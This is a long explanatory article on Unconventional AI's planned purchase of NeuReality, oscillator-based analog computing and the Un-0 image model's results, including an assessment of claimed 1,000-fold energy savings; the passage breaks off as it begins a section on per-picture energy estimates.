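# Unconventional AI's acquisition of the chip company NeuReality

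## What was agreed, and who the two companies are

Unconventional AI has agreed to buy NeuReality, the two companies announced on 26 October 2026. Unconventional AI is a startup in Mountain View, California, that designs hardware meant to run artificial intelligence on far less electricity than today's chips. NeuReality is an Israeli company that makes chips and software for serving AI models, which means taking in requests, passing them to a trained model and sending back the results.

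Both boards have approved the agreement, and Unconventional AI aims to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter of 2026, subject to customary conditions, according to *Planned Unconventional AI Deal Would Add Israeli Team to Production Effort* (EconoTimes, 2026), which drew on the companies' announcement. The companies did not disclose a price. *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* (Nellis, 2026), a Reuters report, says Unconventional AI will pay in cash and stock. *אקזיט לניוריאליטי הישראלית* (פיאלקוב, 2026), published two days later in the Israeli trade press, also describes a signed agreement for cash and shares. Neither article gives the proportions. Press estimates of the total range from $150 million to $200 million.

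Most headlines said Unconventional AI was "buying" NeuReality, without distinguishing between signing the deal and closing it. Signing commits both sides to the sale if certain conditions are met. The "customary conditions" in a sale like this are usually shareholder consent, any regulatory clearances the law requires, and no serious damage to the business before closing. At closing, the cash and shares change hands and ownership passes. Until then, NeuReality still belongs to its own shareholders. No report of a closing had appeared by early December 2026, so the combined company is still a plan. This is not a sign of trouble, since the companies' target runs to 31 December.

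### Training, inference and the electricity they use

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model produces useful results. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply or a picture. A developer trains each version of a model roughly once, but inference happens every time somebody uses it, so the cost of inference grows with the number of users.

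Both jobs consist mostly of linear algebra, which means multiplying and adding enormous arrays of numbers. An accelerator is a chip that does this arithmetic, and the most common kind is the graphics processor, or GPU, which does many of the multiplications at the same time. A general-purpose chip, the host processor or CPU, receives the requests, puts the data into a usable form and directs the accelerators. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025) describes the same division of labor, in which the CPU organizes the raw data and circuits optimized for linear algebra then process it. Unconventional AI wants to replace the accelerator, while NeuReality has worked on what surrounds it.

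Bornstein, Appenzeller and Raghuram (2025) wrote in *Investing in Unconventional* that training a leading model typically takes hundreds of thousands of GPUs, that the clusters used for inference are often as large or larger, and that new data centers drawing more than one gigawatt have become routine. All three work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested in Unconventional AI. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, reportedly took 1,287 megawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt site at full draw would use in under 80 minutes. The GPT-3 figure comes from Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, which takes it from a 2023 article by the researcher Alex de Vries.

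A data center cannot draw more power than its grid connection supplies, which limits how many answers its AI models can produce. The maximum number of answers per second is the available power divided by the energy each answer uses. To produce more, an operator has to find more power or use less energy per answer. Halving the energy per answer increases output as much as doubling the grid connection, without the wait for new power lines and generating plants.

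The timing of that limit can only be forecast, and the starkest forecasts here come from people with a stake in the answer. When Unconventional AI launched in December 2025, it warned that global energy supply could constrain computing within three to four years if projections hold, according to a summary of the announcement in *Unconventional AI* (Chowdhry, 2025). The venture firm DCVC, another investor, argues on its *Unconventional AI* page that data centers may soon need more power than the grid can carry. *The next substrate for intelligence*, Krishnamoorthy's slide presentation for the company, calls energy the most important barrier to scaling AI. These warnings all rest on projected demand, and supply can grow too. But a chip that needed much less power would be valuable well before any general shortage, because power costs money and takes time to connect.

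The company's preferred evidence that far less energy could be enough is the human brain. The page for *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025), an interview between Unconventional AI's chief executive and one of its investors, compares the 20 watts a brain uses with the 4 percent of US grid electricity that data centers consume. At 20 watts each, 50 million brains could run on one gigawatt. The comparison shows that a physical system can be intelligent on very little power, but it doesn't show how to build one in silicon, and a brain and a data center do rather different work.

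### Digital and analog computing

Nearly all computers today are digital. Their chips are made of transistors, tiny switches that either let current through or block it, and these two states represent 1 and 0. A number is a row of these 1s and 0s, called bits. To add two numbers, the chip flips a series of switches, and each flip uses a little energy. Most chips also have a clock that sets the pace of the work, and SiliconANGLE notes that these chips move electricity between their circuits even when they are not calculating.

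Analog computing uses continuously varying physical quantities, such as voltages or timings, in place of bits. If the strength of a current represents a number, joining two wires adds two numbers because their currents combine, and no switch has to flip. Analog computing is less precise, however, because currents drift with temperature and pick up noise, and no two circuits are manufactured quite alike. A digital circuit only has to distinguish "on" from "off", so small disturbances don't affect the result. This is a large part of why digital computers replaced analog ones. In explaining why their firm had invested, Bornstein and colleagues concede that analog computers have had trouble scaling up in the past.

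They think the approach is worth trying again because AI may suit such machines better than most computing does. They argue that training a model amounts to approximating a probability distribution, which describes how likely each output is. A GPU has to represent that distribution as a huge array of exact numbers. A chip whose physical behavior followed the distribution could skip that step and, they write, might in theory use roughly 1,000 times less power. This figure is a target, and EconoTimes points out that the company has not reported reaching it. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel’s NeuReality* (2026), a report in the Israeli business daily, nevertheless states as fact that the technology is 1,000 times more efficient than Nvidia's.

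The company does not plan a purely analog machine. Job postings that SiliconANGLE examined in December 2025 described a "system-on-chip", a single piece of silicon that holds several kinds of processor. It was to include an ordinary CPU, modules based on other companies' designs, and mixed-signal circuits, which combine analog and digital parts.

### Unconventional AI and its investors

Four people founded Unconventional AI in 2025. Naveen Rao, the chief executive, has built and sold two companies. Intel bought the first, the AI chip startup Nervana, for more than $400 million, and Rao ran AI products at Intel until 2020. The second, MosaicML, made AI software. The data company Databricks bought it in 2023 for $1.3 billion according to Nellis, or $1.4 billion according to SiliconANGLE, and Rao then led AI at Databricks.

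Two of the other founders are academics. Michael Carbin, an associate professor at MIT, leads its Programming Systems Group and has worked on machine learning. Sara Achour, an assistant professor of computer science and electrical engineering at Stanford, studies how to compute using the natural behavior of physical materials and devices. MeeLan Lee, a former Google engineer, is vice president of engineering. According to Bornstein and colleagues, her job is to turn mixed-signal designs into working chips, which may be the hardest assignment of the four.

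The founders had not committed to one kind of physics at the start. Bornstein and colleagues listed oscillators (circuits that repeat a cycle), thermodynamics and spiking neurons as possible directions for the team. The company's first published model, from June 2026, used oscillators, but only in simulation on conventional hardware.

According to Globes, Unconventional AI raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion within two months of its founding, in one of the largest seed rounds ever. A seed round is normally a startup's first and smallest sale of shares to outside investors. The company announced the round on 8 December 2025. The venture firms Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz led it, and the other investors included Sequoia, Lux Capital, DCVC, Future Ventures and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to Chowdhry. Rao put in $10 million of his own. He told Bloomberg that the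 round was the first phase of a plan that could reach $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation*.

Jeff Bezos was one of more than half a dozen investors who joined a funding round for Unconventional AI that other firms led, and Rao runs the company. *בכ-200 מיליון דולר* (גלעד, 2026), in the Hebrew edition of Globes, covered the NeuReality deal under a headline that translates as "Jeff Bezos's chip company buys an Israeli start-up for about $200 million". That headline could easily lead readers to conclude that Bezos owns Unconventional AI or that Amazon is involved, but neither follows from what the company and its backers have disclosed.

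The $475 million round bought 10.6 percent of Unconventional AI if the $4.5 billion valuation includes the new money, and 9.5 percent if it does not. All the investors in the round, including Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz, therefore received about a tenth of the company between them, and Bezos received some part of that tenth. SiliconANGLE, which also put Bezos in its headline, gives no figure for his contribution. A Russian-language report from Israel, NEWSru.co.il's *Компания, в которую инвестировал Безос, покупает израильскую NeuReality за $200 млн* (2026), correctly and just as briefly calls Unconventional AI "the company in which Bezos invested".

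### NeuReality and the people who would move

Moshe Tanach, Tzvika Shmueli and Yossi Kasus founded NeuReality in 2019. Globes reports that between them they had worked at Intel, the chipmaker Marvell, the networking hardware maker Mellanox (now part of Nvidia), and Habana Labs, an Israeli AI chip company that Intel bought. Globes also describes DesignArt, which made chips for mobile networks, as Tanach's startup and says he sold it in 2012. NeuReality's *About Us* instead says he was an associate vice president for research and development there, working on 4G base stations, and that Qualcomm later acquired the firm. NeuReality's version is probably the safer one. It also credits him with taking complex wireless and networking products to mass production at Marvell and Intel, experience that is directly relevant to why Unconventional AI wanted this team.

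NeuReality's first chip, the NR1, was a "server-on-a-chip" that came with a software kit and was meant to make inference simpler and cheaper, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. Press reports tend to call NeuReality an AI chip company, which is true but may wrongly suggest that the NR1 was a rival to Nvidia's GPUs. According to EconoTimes, NeuReality now lists products including an operating system for inference, a network chip and a CPU designed for AI. Rao, the buyer's chief executive, had invested in NeuReality early and served on its board before the deal.

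Tanach and the rest of the founding team are expected to join Unconventional AI, along with most of NeuReality's management and its research and development staff. Globes and Reuters both put the number at about 40. According to Globes, they work in Tel Aviv and in Caesarea, on the coast to the north, and Unconventional AI has a similar number of people in California. The purchase would therefore roughly double Unconventional AI's headcount and leave about half of the combined staff in Israel. Unconventional AI says it intends to keep an engineering presence there, but it has not published any commitment on how large that presence will be or how long it will last.

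Globes reported that some NeuReality employees in sales, marketing and finance will lose their jobs. EconoTimes, relaying that report, attributed the cuts to overlap with existing roles. The companies' announcement did not mention layoffs, so the claim rests on Globes alone. It is plausible, because Unconventional AI has no product on sale and therefore has more use for chip designers than for salespeople. Globes did not say how many people would be dismissed or how many NeuReality employs, so the share of staff affected is unclear.

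## How coupled oscillators compute, and what Unconventional AI's first model showed

A conventional chip computes by carrying out a list of instructions. Unconventional AI wants to build a machine whose circuits would influence one another for a fixed time, and the state they ended in would be the result. The circuits are oscillators, which repeat a cycle. Each oscillator has a phase, the point it has reached in its cycle, written as an angle from 0° to 360°. The phases form a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change over time by fixed rules.

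Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026), the post announcing the company's first model, compares oscillators to two metronomes standing on one table. Each metronome has its own rate, but the table carries a little of its motion to the other. Depending on how they affect each other, they end up swinging either together or in opposite directions. A coupling is a connection through which one oscillator pulls or pushes another's phase. Un-0 has thousands of oscillators and a coupling for every pair, and training it consists largely of finding good values for those couplings.

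Engineers have built computers from oscillators before. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) describes the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to replace vacuum tubes with components whose phase stood for a bit, and MUSASINO-1, a Japanese computer of 1957 built from such components. These designs were still digital because each phase stood for a 1 or a 0, whereas Un-0 uses the full range of phase angles.

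### The Kuramoto model

The standard equations for coupled oscillators come from the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, who published them in 1975. There is one equation for each oscillator:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, and dθᵢ/dt is how fast that phase is changing. The natural frequency ωᵢ is the speed at which the oscillator would cycle on its own. Kᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling from oscillator j to oscillator i, and Σⱼ adds up the effects of all the other oscillators.

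The sine makes each effect depend on the gap between two phases. The effect is zero when the oscillators are in step, greatest when they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and zero again at half a cycle. If oscillator j is slightly ahead of i, the sine is positive, so a positive K speeds i up and narrows the gap, while a negative K slows i down and widens it.

The couplings between N oscillators form a matrix with N rows and N columns. This matrix and the oscillators' natural frequencies are the parameters of the physical part of Un-0, like the weights in an ordinary neural network.

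### Two oscillators

The smallest case can be solved on paper. Take two oscillators with the same natural frequency ω and the same coupling K in both directions:

dθ₁/dt = ω + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Call the gap between them δ = θ₂ − θ₁ and subtract the first equation from the second. The frequencies cancel. Since sin(−δ) is the same as −sin δ, the two coupling terms combine into one:

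dδ/dt = −2K sin δ

The solution is tan(δ/2) = tan(δ₀/2) × e^(−2Kt), where δ₀ is the starting gap and t is time. If K is 1 and the oscillators start 90° apart, tan(δ₀/2) is tan(45°), or 1. After one time unit, tan(δ/2) is e^(−2), or about 0.135, so the gap has shrunk to about 15°. After two time units it is about 2°. If K is −1, the gap instead grows to about 165° after one time unit and then approaches 180°.

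With coupling alone, a pair of oscillators can only end in step or in opposition, but different natural frequencies allow angles in between. If the second oscillator's natural frequency exceeds the first's by Δ, the equation becomes dδ/dt = Δ − 2K sin δ, and the gap δ stops changing when sin δ = Δ/2K. With K = 1 and Δ = 1, the faster oscillator stays 30° ahead. If Δ is larger than 2K, no angle satisfies the condition and the faster oscillator keeps lapping the slower one. Two connected oscillators therefore settle into the same rhythm only when the coupling is strong enough for the difference in their rates, although Live Science wrote that they eventually will even if their rates are completely different.

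### Three oscillators and a pattern

With three oscillators, the couplings begin to determine a pattern. If all three have the same frequency and repel one another, with every K equal to −1, each pair on its own would settle 180° apart. All three pairs can't do this at once, because two oscillators that are both opposite the first must be in step with each other. Physicists call this conflict frustration, and Allibhoy and Pasqualetti describe it as a common property of networks whose connections compete.

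Suppose the three oscillators start at 0°, 90° and 180°, measured relative to their shared rotation. The two outer oscillators push the middle one equally in opposite directions, so it stays at 90°. The first drifts backward to −30° and the third forward to 210°. All three are then 120° apart and the pushes on each cancel, so the pattern holds.

If the coupling between the first and second oscillators is changed to K = +1, so that they attract each other, and the other couplings stay the same, the pattern changes. From the same starting phases, the first and second oscillators both settle at 30° and the third settles opposite them, at 210°. Changing the sign of one number thus turns an evenly spaced pattern into a "two against one" pattern. Someone could produce a particular pattern by choosing the couplings, and with thousands of oscillators there are millions of them.

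The starting phases matter too. Three oscillators that repel one another can settle around the circle in the order 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2, depending on where they start. So the starting phases select among the outcomes the couplings allow. An image generator needs both the limits and the variation, because its pictures of ships, for example, should all look like ships but differ from one another.

There is another way to describe the settling. When couplings are equal in both directions and all frequencies are the same, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti show that the oscillators always move so as to reduce the quantity

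E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ cos(θⱼ − θᵢ)

which physicists call an energy. For the three repelling oscillators it falls from −1 at the start to −1.5, the lowest value possible. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is the usual picture, with the couplings giving the valley its shape. This energy is a mathematical score for a set of phases. It is not the electricity that a chip would use.

### From random phases to an image

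Unconventional AI released Un-0, a series of models, on 25 June 2026, together with the trained parameters and the code for training and testing. SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) reports six models, ranging from 1,024 to 16,384 oscillators.

To make a picture, the program gives every oscillator in the main pool a random phase, then lets the phases evolve under the learned couplings and frequencies. At a fixed time it stops and records all the phases. This list of angles is a compressed description of an image, and a decoder, a conventional neural network, turns it into colored pixels. Unconventional AI's page for the downloadable model, *Un-0*, describes the same sequence of random phases, "latent" phases and decoded picture.

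Most current image generators are diffusion models, which also start from randomness, in this case a picture of pure static. A large neural network estimates which part of the picture is noise and removes some of it. It usually takes 20 to 50 such passes, according to Live Science. In Un-0, the evolution of the oscillators replaces these passes, and a fairly small neural network runs once, at the end.

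Un-0's oscillators, however, were simulated in software on ordinary digital hardware. The company says so in its post, and SiliconANGLE and The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* both reported it clearly. Live Science doesn't explain this until well into its article, which opens by describing "a network of physical oscillators", a phrase a hurried reader could easily take literally.

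A simulation replaces continuous motion with many small steps. At each step, the program calculates how fast every phase is changing and moves it by that speed multiplied by a short time. With 16,384 oscillators, the coupling matrix has about 268 million entries, and every step uses all of them. The trigonometric identity sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) = sin θⱼ cos θᵢ − cos θⱼ sin θᵢ reduces the calculation to two multiplications of that matrix by a list of numbers. GPUs do this kind of linear algebra well, but it is the work the company hopes to have physical oscillators do instead. The simulation therefore doesn't measure how much electricity real oscillators would save.

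Unconventional AI therefore goes too far when it writes in its post that Un-0 "validates" that modern AI work can run more efficiently on physical systems than on today's hardware. The model supports a narrower claim, that equations a circuit could obey can be trained to produce recognizable pictures. This result is still useful, because without it there would be little reason to build the circuit.

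The company chose oscillators largely because they are easy to make. It says it could build them directly in CMOS, the standard chipmaking technology, so that the currents in the circuit would follow the Kuramoto equation without the chip having to calculate it. SiliconANGLE notes that CPUs already contain oscillators, which set the pace for their other circuits. According to The Next Web, the company has in mind ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of switches, each of which reverses the signal from the one before, so the loop can never settle. Making one is routine, but connecting thousands of them to one another is much harder.

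Unconventional AI was also not the first to generate images with Kuramoto's equation. In *Kuramoto Orientation Diffusion Models*, Song, Keller and colleagues (2025) added randomness to the equation and built it into a diffusion model for fingerprints, textures and other images full of directional patterns. The company acknowledges that the basic component is not new. It contributed by making a large group of oscillators the core of the model and testing the result on harder and more varied pictures.

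### How the company trained it

Training had to find values for the couplings, the frequencies and the decoder's weights. The company trained separate models on two public collections of labeled pictures. CIFAR-10 contains small color images in ten classes, such as ships, trucks and horses. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, and the company used smaller versions of the pictures.

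A diffusion model has a convenient training method. The developer adds noise to a real photograph and has the network estimate what the noise was. Since the developer added it, the right answer is known for every step. With oscillators, nobody knows what 4,096 phases should be halfway through making a picture of a ship, and there is no particular ship that a given random start should lead to. The developer can grade only the finished pictures, and only by whether they resemble real ones as a group. The company acknowledges this drawback in its post, in a line that a reader quoted on Hacker News, saying that the method needs "a more complex loss that operates given only generated samples". The loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible.

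A later academic model faced the same difficulty, and its published training method gives an example of such a loss. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), from the University of Rochester and Rice University, presents image generators that resemble Un-0. During training, the program generates a batch of pictures of one class and passes them through DINOv2, an existing image-recognition network that converts each picture into a list of features. It also passes real pictures of that class through DINOv2, then works out which way each generated picture's features should move to fit in better with the real ones.

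By itself, this comparison pulls all the generated pictures toward an average. The program therefore makes the same comparison between the generated batch and a second generated batch, which measures the strength of that pull, and subtracts the result. This gives a target for each picture. The program then works backward from the gap between pictures and targets, first through the decoder and then through the simulated evolution, to find how much each parameter contributed to the gap. It changes all the parameters slightly to make the gap smaller. Repeating this many times trains the dynamics and the decoder together.

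### How Un-0 selects a class

A user of Un-0 picks a class from a fixed list, such as "volcano" or "jellyfish", instead of writing a description. The model then steers random phases toward a picture of that class using a second, smaller group of oscillators. These pull on the main pool through one-way couplings, which means the pool doesn't affect them in return.

When the user asks for a different class, the couplings from the small group to the pool probably change. The company's diagram labels these couplings a "class conditional matrix", which means that they depend on the class, and Sun and colleagues read the design in the same way. Live Science instead describes the couplings as preset and the small group's starting angles as the prompt, so that a new class would need only new starting angles, but the company's label is better evidence than a journalist's paraphrase.

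In a simulation the distinction hardly matters, because changing a coupling means loading a different number. On a chip, a coupling may be a physical component whose strength somebody has to set and check. Sun and colleagues argue that rewriting and recalibrating couplings every time the class changes could take more work than generating the picture. The seriousness of the problem depends on the hardware and its use. A machine that made a thousand pictures of ships in a row would need its couplings set only once, while one that served requests from many people would need them reset constantly.

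Most of Un-0's couplings would not need rewriting. For the version with 4,096 oscillators, Sun and colleagues list 19.43 million parameters, of which 2.33 million belong to the decoder. A complete coupling matrix for the main pool accounts for another 16.8 million. That leaves roughly 0.3 million for everything else, including the couplings for all ten classes. The company keeps that number low by using a "low-rank" matrix, which a program can rebuild from a few short lists of numbers. But multiplying out those lists gives a separate value for every connection between the small group and the pool, and a chip that implemented each connection separately would have to reset all of those values.

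### What the scores mean

Researchers usually grade image generators with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. Lower is better. To calculate it, a program passes thousands of real and generated pictures through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records a list of features for each picture. It then finds the average of each feature and how the features vary together. With μ for the averages and C for the table of variations, the distance between the real set r and the generated set g is

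FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Cᵣ + C_g − 2(CᵣC_g)^½)

where Tr means the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. Two identical sets score zero. The first part grows when the generated pictures are wrong on average, and the second when they vary too little or in the wrong ways. FID grades a whole collection, so a good score doesn't guarantee that any one picture is convincing.

Un-0 scored 8.86 on CIFAR-10 with 4,096 oscillators and 6.74 on ImageNet with 16,384. More oscillators improved the scores on both datasets. Live Science reports that a model with 6,656 oscillators scored 8.41 on ImageNet. It also gives a CIFAR-10 score of 8.76, while Sun and colleagues give 8.86. The most likely reason for the difference is that FID comes in several versions. Sun and colleagues use "clean-FID", which standardizes how the program resizes pictures before comparing them. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores can't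 be used to compare the quality of Un-0's pictures across the two datasets, since each score measures the distance to a different set of real images.

Unconventional AI said Un-0 was, to its knowledge, the most capable image generator yet to use a simulated physical system. It said that Un-0 matched the quality of leading conventional methods at their release, including Google's BigGAN from 2018 and OpenAI's iDDPM from 2021. It warned that these comparisons were only reference points, because the measurements were not identical. It also said that conventional generators remain better in absolute quality and need fewer parameters for the same result.

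### The comparison with Stable Diffusion

Press coverage was less cautious. The Next Web reported that Un-0 produces results comparable to "state-of-the-art diffusion models like Stable Diffusion". Stable Diffusion is a widely used image generator whose first public version, released in 2022, made images of 512 by 512 pixels.

Un-0's CIFAR-10 pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon, and its ImageNet pictures measure 64 by 64. The first Stable Diffusion made pictures of 512 by 512, which have 64 times as many pixels as Un-0's larger format and 256 times as many as its smaller one. A viewer can tell a volcano from a jellyfish at 64 by 64, but the pictures are too small to show the fine detail by which people judge modern image generators.

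The tasks also differ. Stable Diffusion generates images from free text, such as a request for an astronaut riding a horse. Un-0 generates images from a fixed set of 10 or 1,000 classes, and neither of its benchmarks tests whether a picture matches a sentence. The comparison in The Next Web is therefore invalid, even if the models have a similar FID on a small-image benchmark.

CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet pictures are normal tests for a new method, and conventional generators also started with them, so the small size of Un-0's pictures isn't a sign of failure. Stable Diffusion does most of its computation on a compressed grid of 64 by 64 positions, and a decoder then expands the result to full size. An oscillator model might scale up to larger pictures in a similar way, but Un-0's results don't show that it would.

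### Changing a bias in place of the couplings

Sun and colleagues set out to keep all the couplings fixed. In their version of the oscillator model, each class has its own list of biases, one for each oscillator:

dθᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) − bᵢ sin θᵢ

The new term ties oscillator i to a reference phase of 0°. A positive bias bᵢ pulls the oscillator toward 0°, and a negative one pushes it toward 180°. The natural frequencies drop out of the equation because all the oscillators in this model share the same one, which should make the circuit easier to build.

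Two oscillators that repel each other, with K at −1, show the effect. If the first has a bias of +1 and the second has none, the first settles at 0° and the second at 180°. If the first oscillator's bias changes to −1, they swap places, even though the coupling is the same. In terms of the valley, the couplings shape the ground and the biases tilt it. With 4,096 oscillators, changing the class means setting 4,096 biases while about 8.4 million couplings stay the same.

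The team also built a second kind of model, based on the Ising model of magnetism. Its units hold a value between −1 and 1 where an oscillator has a phase, and a voltage could represent that value in a circuit. Both kinds ran in simulation, as Un-0 did. The clean-FID scores on CIFAR-10 were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Units in the model | Un-0 | Oscillators with biases | Ising units with biases |
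|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11.16 | 10.86 | 11.57 |
| 2,048 | 9.38 | 8.26 | 7.62 |
| 4,096 | 8.86 | 5.37 | 6.40 |

At the smallest size the three are about equal. At 4,096 units the new oscillator model is well ahead of Un-0, even though it has 10.75 million parameters to Un-0's 19.43 million. Un-0 had been the best generator of its kind on CIFAR-10 for about two months. Sun and colleagues report the best of three training runs for their own models, which makes their results look slightly better, but the largest oscillator model averaged 5.41, so choosing the best run explains almost none of the gap.

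The models rank differently on the Inception Score, which is higher when a recognition network can classify the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. Un-0 scores highest at all three sizes, though at 4,096 units it leads the new oscillator model by only 10.40 to 10.34. FID deserves more weight because the Inception Score doesn't compare generated pictures with real ones. Still, Un-0's pictures seem to be at least as easy to recognize, even if as a collection they are less like real ones.

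The experiment doesn't establish that the biases caused the better FID, because Sun and colleagues also dropped the separate natural frequencies, made the couplings equal in both directions and used their own training recipe. They tested one of these changes by letting the couplings differ by direction. The largest oscillator model then scored 5.39 with 19.14 million parameters, almost the same size as Un-0, so equal couplings were not the source of the advantage at that size. At 1,024 oscillators, however, the same change worsened the score to 14.15, well behind Un-0. The training recipe may account for much of the difference. The comparison does establish that a model can switch classes without changing its couplings or worsening its FID.

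The team also tested how the model handles inexact component values, which are unavoidable in analog hardware. They trained the large oscillator model with every coupling and bias rounded to 4 or 5 bits, which allows 16 or 32 different values, and with random errors of up to 5 percent added. It scored between 5.13 and 5.37, no worse than the original 5.37. This removes one obvious objection to the approach, although the test covered only errors in stored values, and a real circuit has other faults.

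### How much of the work the decoder does

A conventional neural network, the decoder, produces Un-0's final pixels, which raises the question of how much the oscillators contribute. Shortly after Un-0's release, a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the more of the work software does, the less power can be saved by having oscillators do the rest. The decoder has about 12 percent of Un-0's parameters at 4,096 oscillators, but that share is a poor guide to its importance, because a small part of a model can account for much of its performance.

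An ablation is a more direct test. The experimenter removes or disables one part of a model, trains the rest and measures how much worse it performs. Sun and colleagues did this twice with their 4,096-oscillator model, averaging three runs each time. First they kept the oscillators but froze the couplings at random values, so training could change only the biases and the decoder. The mean FID rose from 5.41 to 10.02. Then they removed the oscillators and gave the decoder random numbers plus a learned adjustment for each class. The mean FID was 10.14.

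In these results, learned couplings cut the model's FID nearly in half. With random couplings, the model did about as well as it did with no oscillators, so the benefit comes from training the couplings.

The decoder also contributed substantially, though. Without the dynamics, it still scored 10.14, better than the smallest complete Un-0 model, although this decoder alone had more parameters than that whole model (2.33 million against 1.29 million). The Ising version relied more on its dynamics, and removing them worsened its mean FID from 6.53 to 18.19. Its decoder had only 0.58 million parameters, so the dynamics may contribute more when the decoder is smaller, but the evidence is weak because the two models also differ in other ways.

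The FID scores don't show that the decoder contributes half of the full model's performance. FID can't be divided into shares, and a drop from 10 to 5 isn't equivalent to one from 15 to 10. The decoder also learned a different task in each experiment. On its own, it had to generate a whole picture from random numbers, while in the full model it could learn to translate phases that the oscillators had already organized.

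The result doesn't establish how much Un-0's oscillators contribute. Un-0's decoder at this size also has 2.33 million parameters, and Un-0's score of 8.86 is only 1.3 points better than the 10.14 that Sun and colleagues got from a decoder alone. But that decoder was trained with the Rochester and Rice recipe, which may be better than Unconventional AI's. With Unconventional AI's recipe, a decoder alone might score 9, which would make the oscillators' contribution look negligible, or 20, which would make it look decisive. Un-0 also has varied frequencies and a separate group of oscillators for choosing the class, and the model that Sun and colleagues tested had neither. Measuring the decoder's contribution in Un-0 requires removing the oscillators from Un-0 itself and retraining the rest with the company's own method. Unconventional AI released its training and ablation code along with the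 model, so outsiders can run that experiment too.

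## Where a 1,000-fold energy saving would have to come from

Un-0 ran on ordinary digital hardware, so it could not test Unconventional AI's main promise of lower energy use. Krishnamoorthy's slides for the company give the goal as "1000x efficiency in 5 years", with no baseline. Nellis describes it as chips 1,000 times more energy efficient than "current offerings". *Careers at Unconventional AI* (2025), a job listings page from the investor Andreessen Horowitz, gives the most specific version. It describes five to seven parallel projects, each aiming for a 1,000-fold improvement in "performance and/or energy efficiency over current GPUs".

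Because the target says "and/or", a chip that worked 1,000 times as fast and drew 1,000 times the power would meet it without saving any energy per result. The Next Web reported Rao's claim as a thousand-fold cut in power consumption, but power is the rate at which a chip uses energy. A chip that drew a thousandth of the power and took 1,000 times as long would use the same energy for each result. The useful measure is energy per finished picture or word, at equal quality.

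The 1,000-fold figure is relative to current GPUs, and GPUs keep improving. If their efficiency doubled every two years, they would be 5.7 times as efficient after five years. A chip 1,000 times as efficient as today's GPUs would then still be about 180 times as efficient as the GPUs it competed with.

Rao told Reuters that by October 2026 the company had developed its first test chip and nearly finished a second. In June, The Next Web had reported that it had not yet built a test chip. Nellis's Reuters report, the slides and the company's page for Un-0 include no energy measurements from either chip. Without them, readers have to judge the goal from the physics of the circuits and two academic estimates published in 2026.

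### Where the energy goes

A chip that draws one watt uses one joule of energy every second. Each picture takes much less energy, measured in millijoules (mJ, thousandths of a joule), microjoules (μJ, millionths) or nanojoules (nJ, billionths).

Each wire and transistor on a chip holds a little electric charge. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 draws charge from the power supply, and changing it back drains the charge away. Multiplying two numbers flips hundreds or thousands of switches, and an accelerator does trillions of multiplications a second. The clock also uses energy, because the wires that carry its signal to circuits across the chip charge and discharge on every tick.

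Moving data is often the largest use of energy. A model's weights are stored in memory, much of it on separate chips beside the GPU, and the GPU has to move them to its arithmetic circuits to use them. Fetching a number from outside the chip usually takes far more energy than multiplying it. Designers save energy by using each number several times once it has arrived, for example by handling many users' requests together.

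An oscillator chip could avoid much of this. A GPU that simulates Un-0 must compute millions of couplings at every time step. On an oscillator chip, each coupling would be a circuit between two oscillators. Its value would stay in that circuit, and the currents would combine without any multiplication. Sun and colleagues attribute the low energy they project to the core having no clocked arithmetic and moving no data between memory and processor. The number of time steps would also stop mattering, because the circuit settles once, in continuous time.

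The transistors in a ring oscillator switch on and off for as long as it runs, so any energy saving has to come from getting more useful computation out of each switch. This contradicts Live Science's explanation that energy is saved because current flows unobstructed around closed loops and nothing has to force transistors open and shut.

Other costs remain. The chip has to give its oscillators random starting phases, load the couplings, and convert the final phases into digital numbers. Un-0 also needs its decoder, and the surrounding server draws power of its own. A simple formula shows how much these leftovers matter. If a fraction f of the original energy went to the part that the new hardware replaces, and the new hardware does that part s times more cheaply, then

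overall saving = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If the oscillators replaced 99 percent of the work and used no energy, the saving would be 100-fold, because the remaining 1 percent would use as much energy as before. A 1,000-fold saving leaves only 0.1 percent of the original energy for the whole system.

A large saving on one component can therefore produce a much smaller saving for the whole system. A news item from the American Institute of Physics describes a device by Abbasi Jalal and colleagues that replaces the first layer of an image-recognition network with light-sensitive oscillators. Abbasi Jalal says the device uses about a millionth as much energy per operation as a leading GPU. If that layer had used half the network's energy, the network would still need about half as much energy as before.

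### An estimate of 23 microjoules per picture

The estimate closest to Unconventional AI comes from *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), a June paper co-written by Sara Achour, one of the company's founders. Wang and Achour both give Stanford as their affiliation, and they describe their own design, which may differ from the company's chip.

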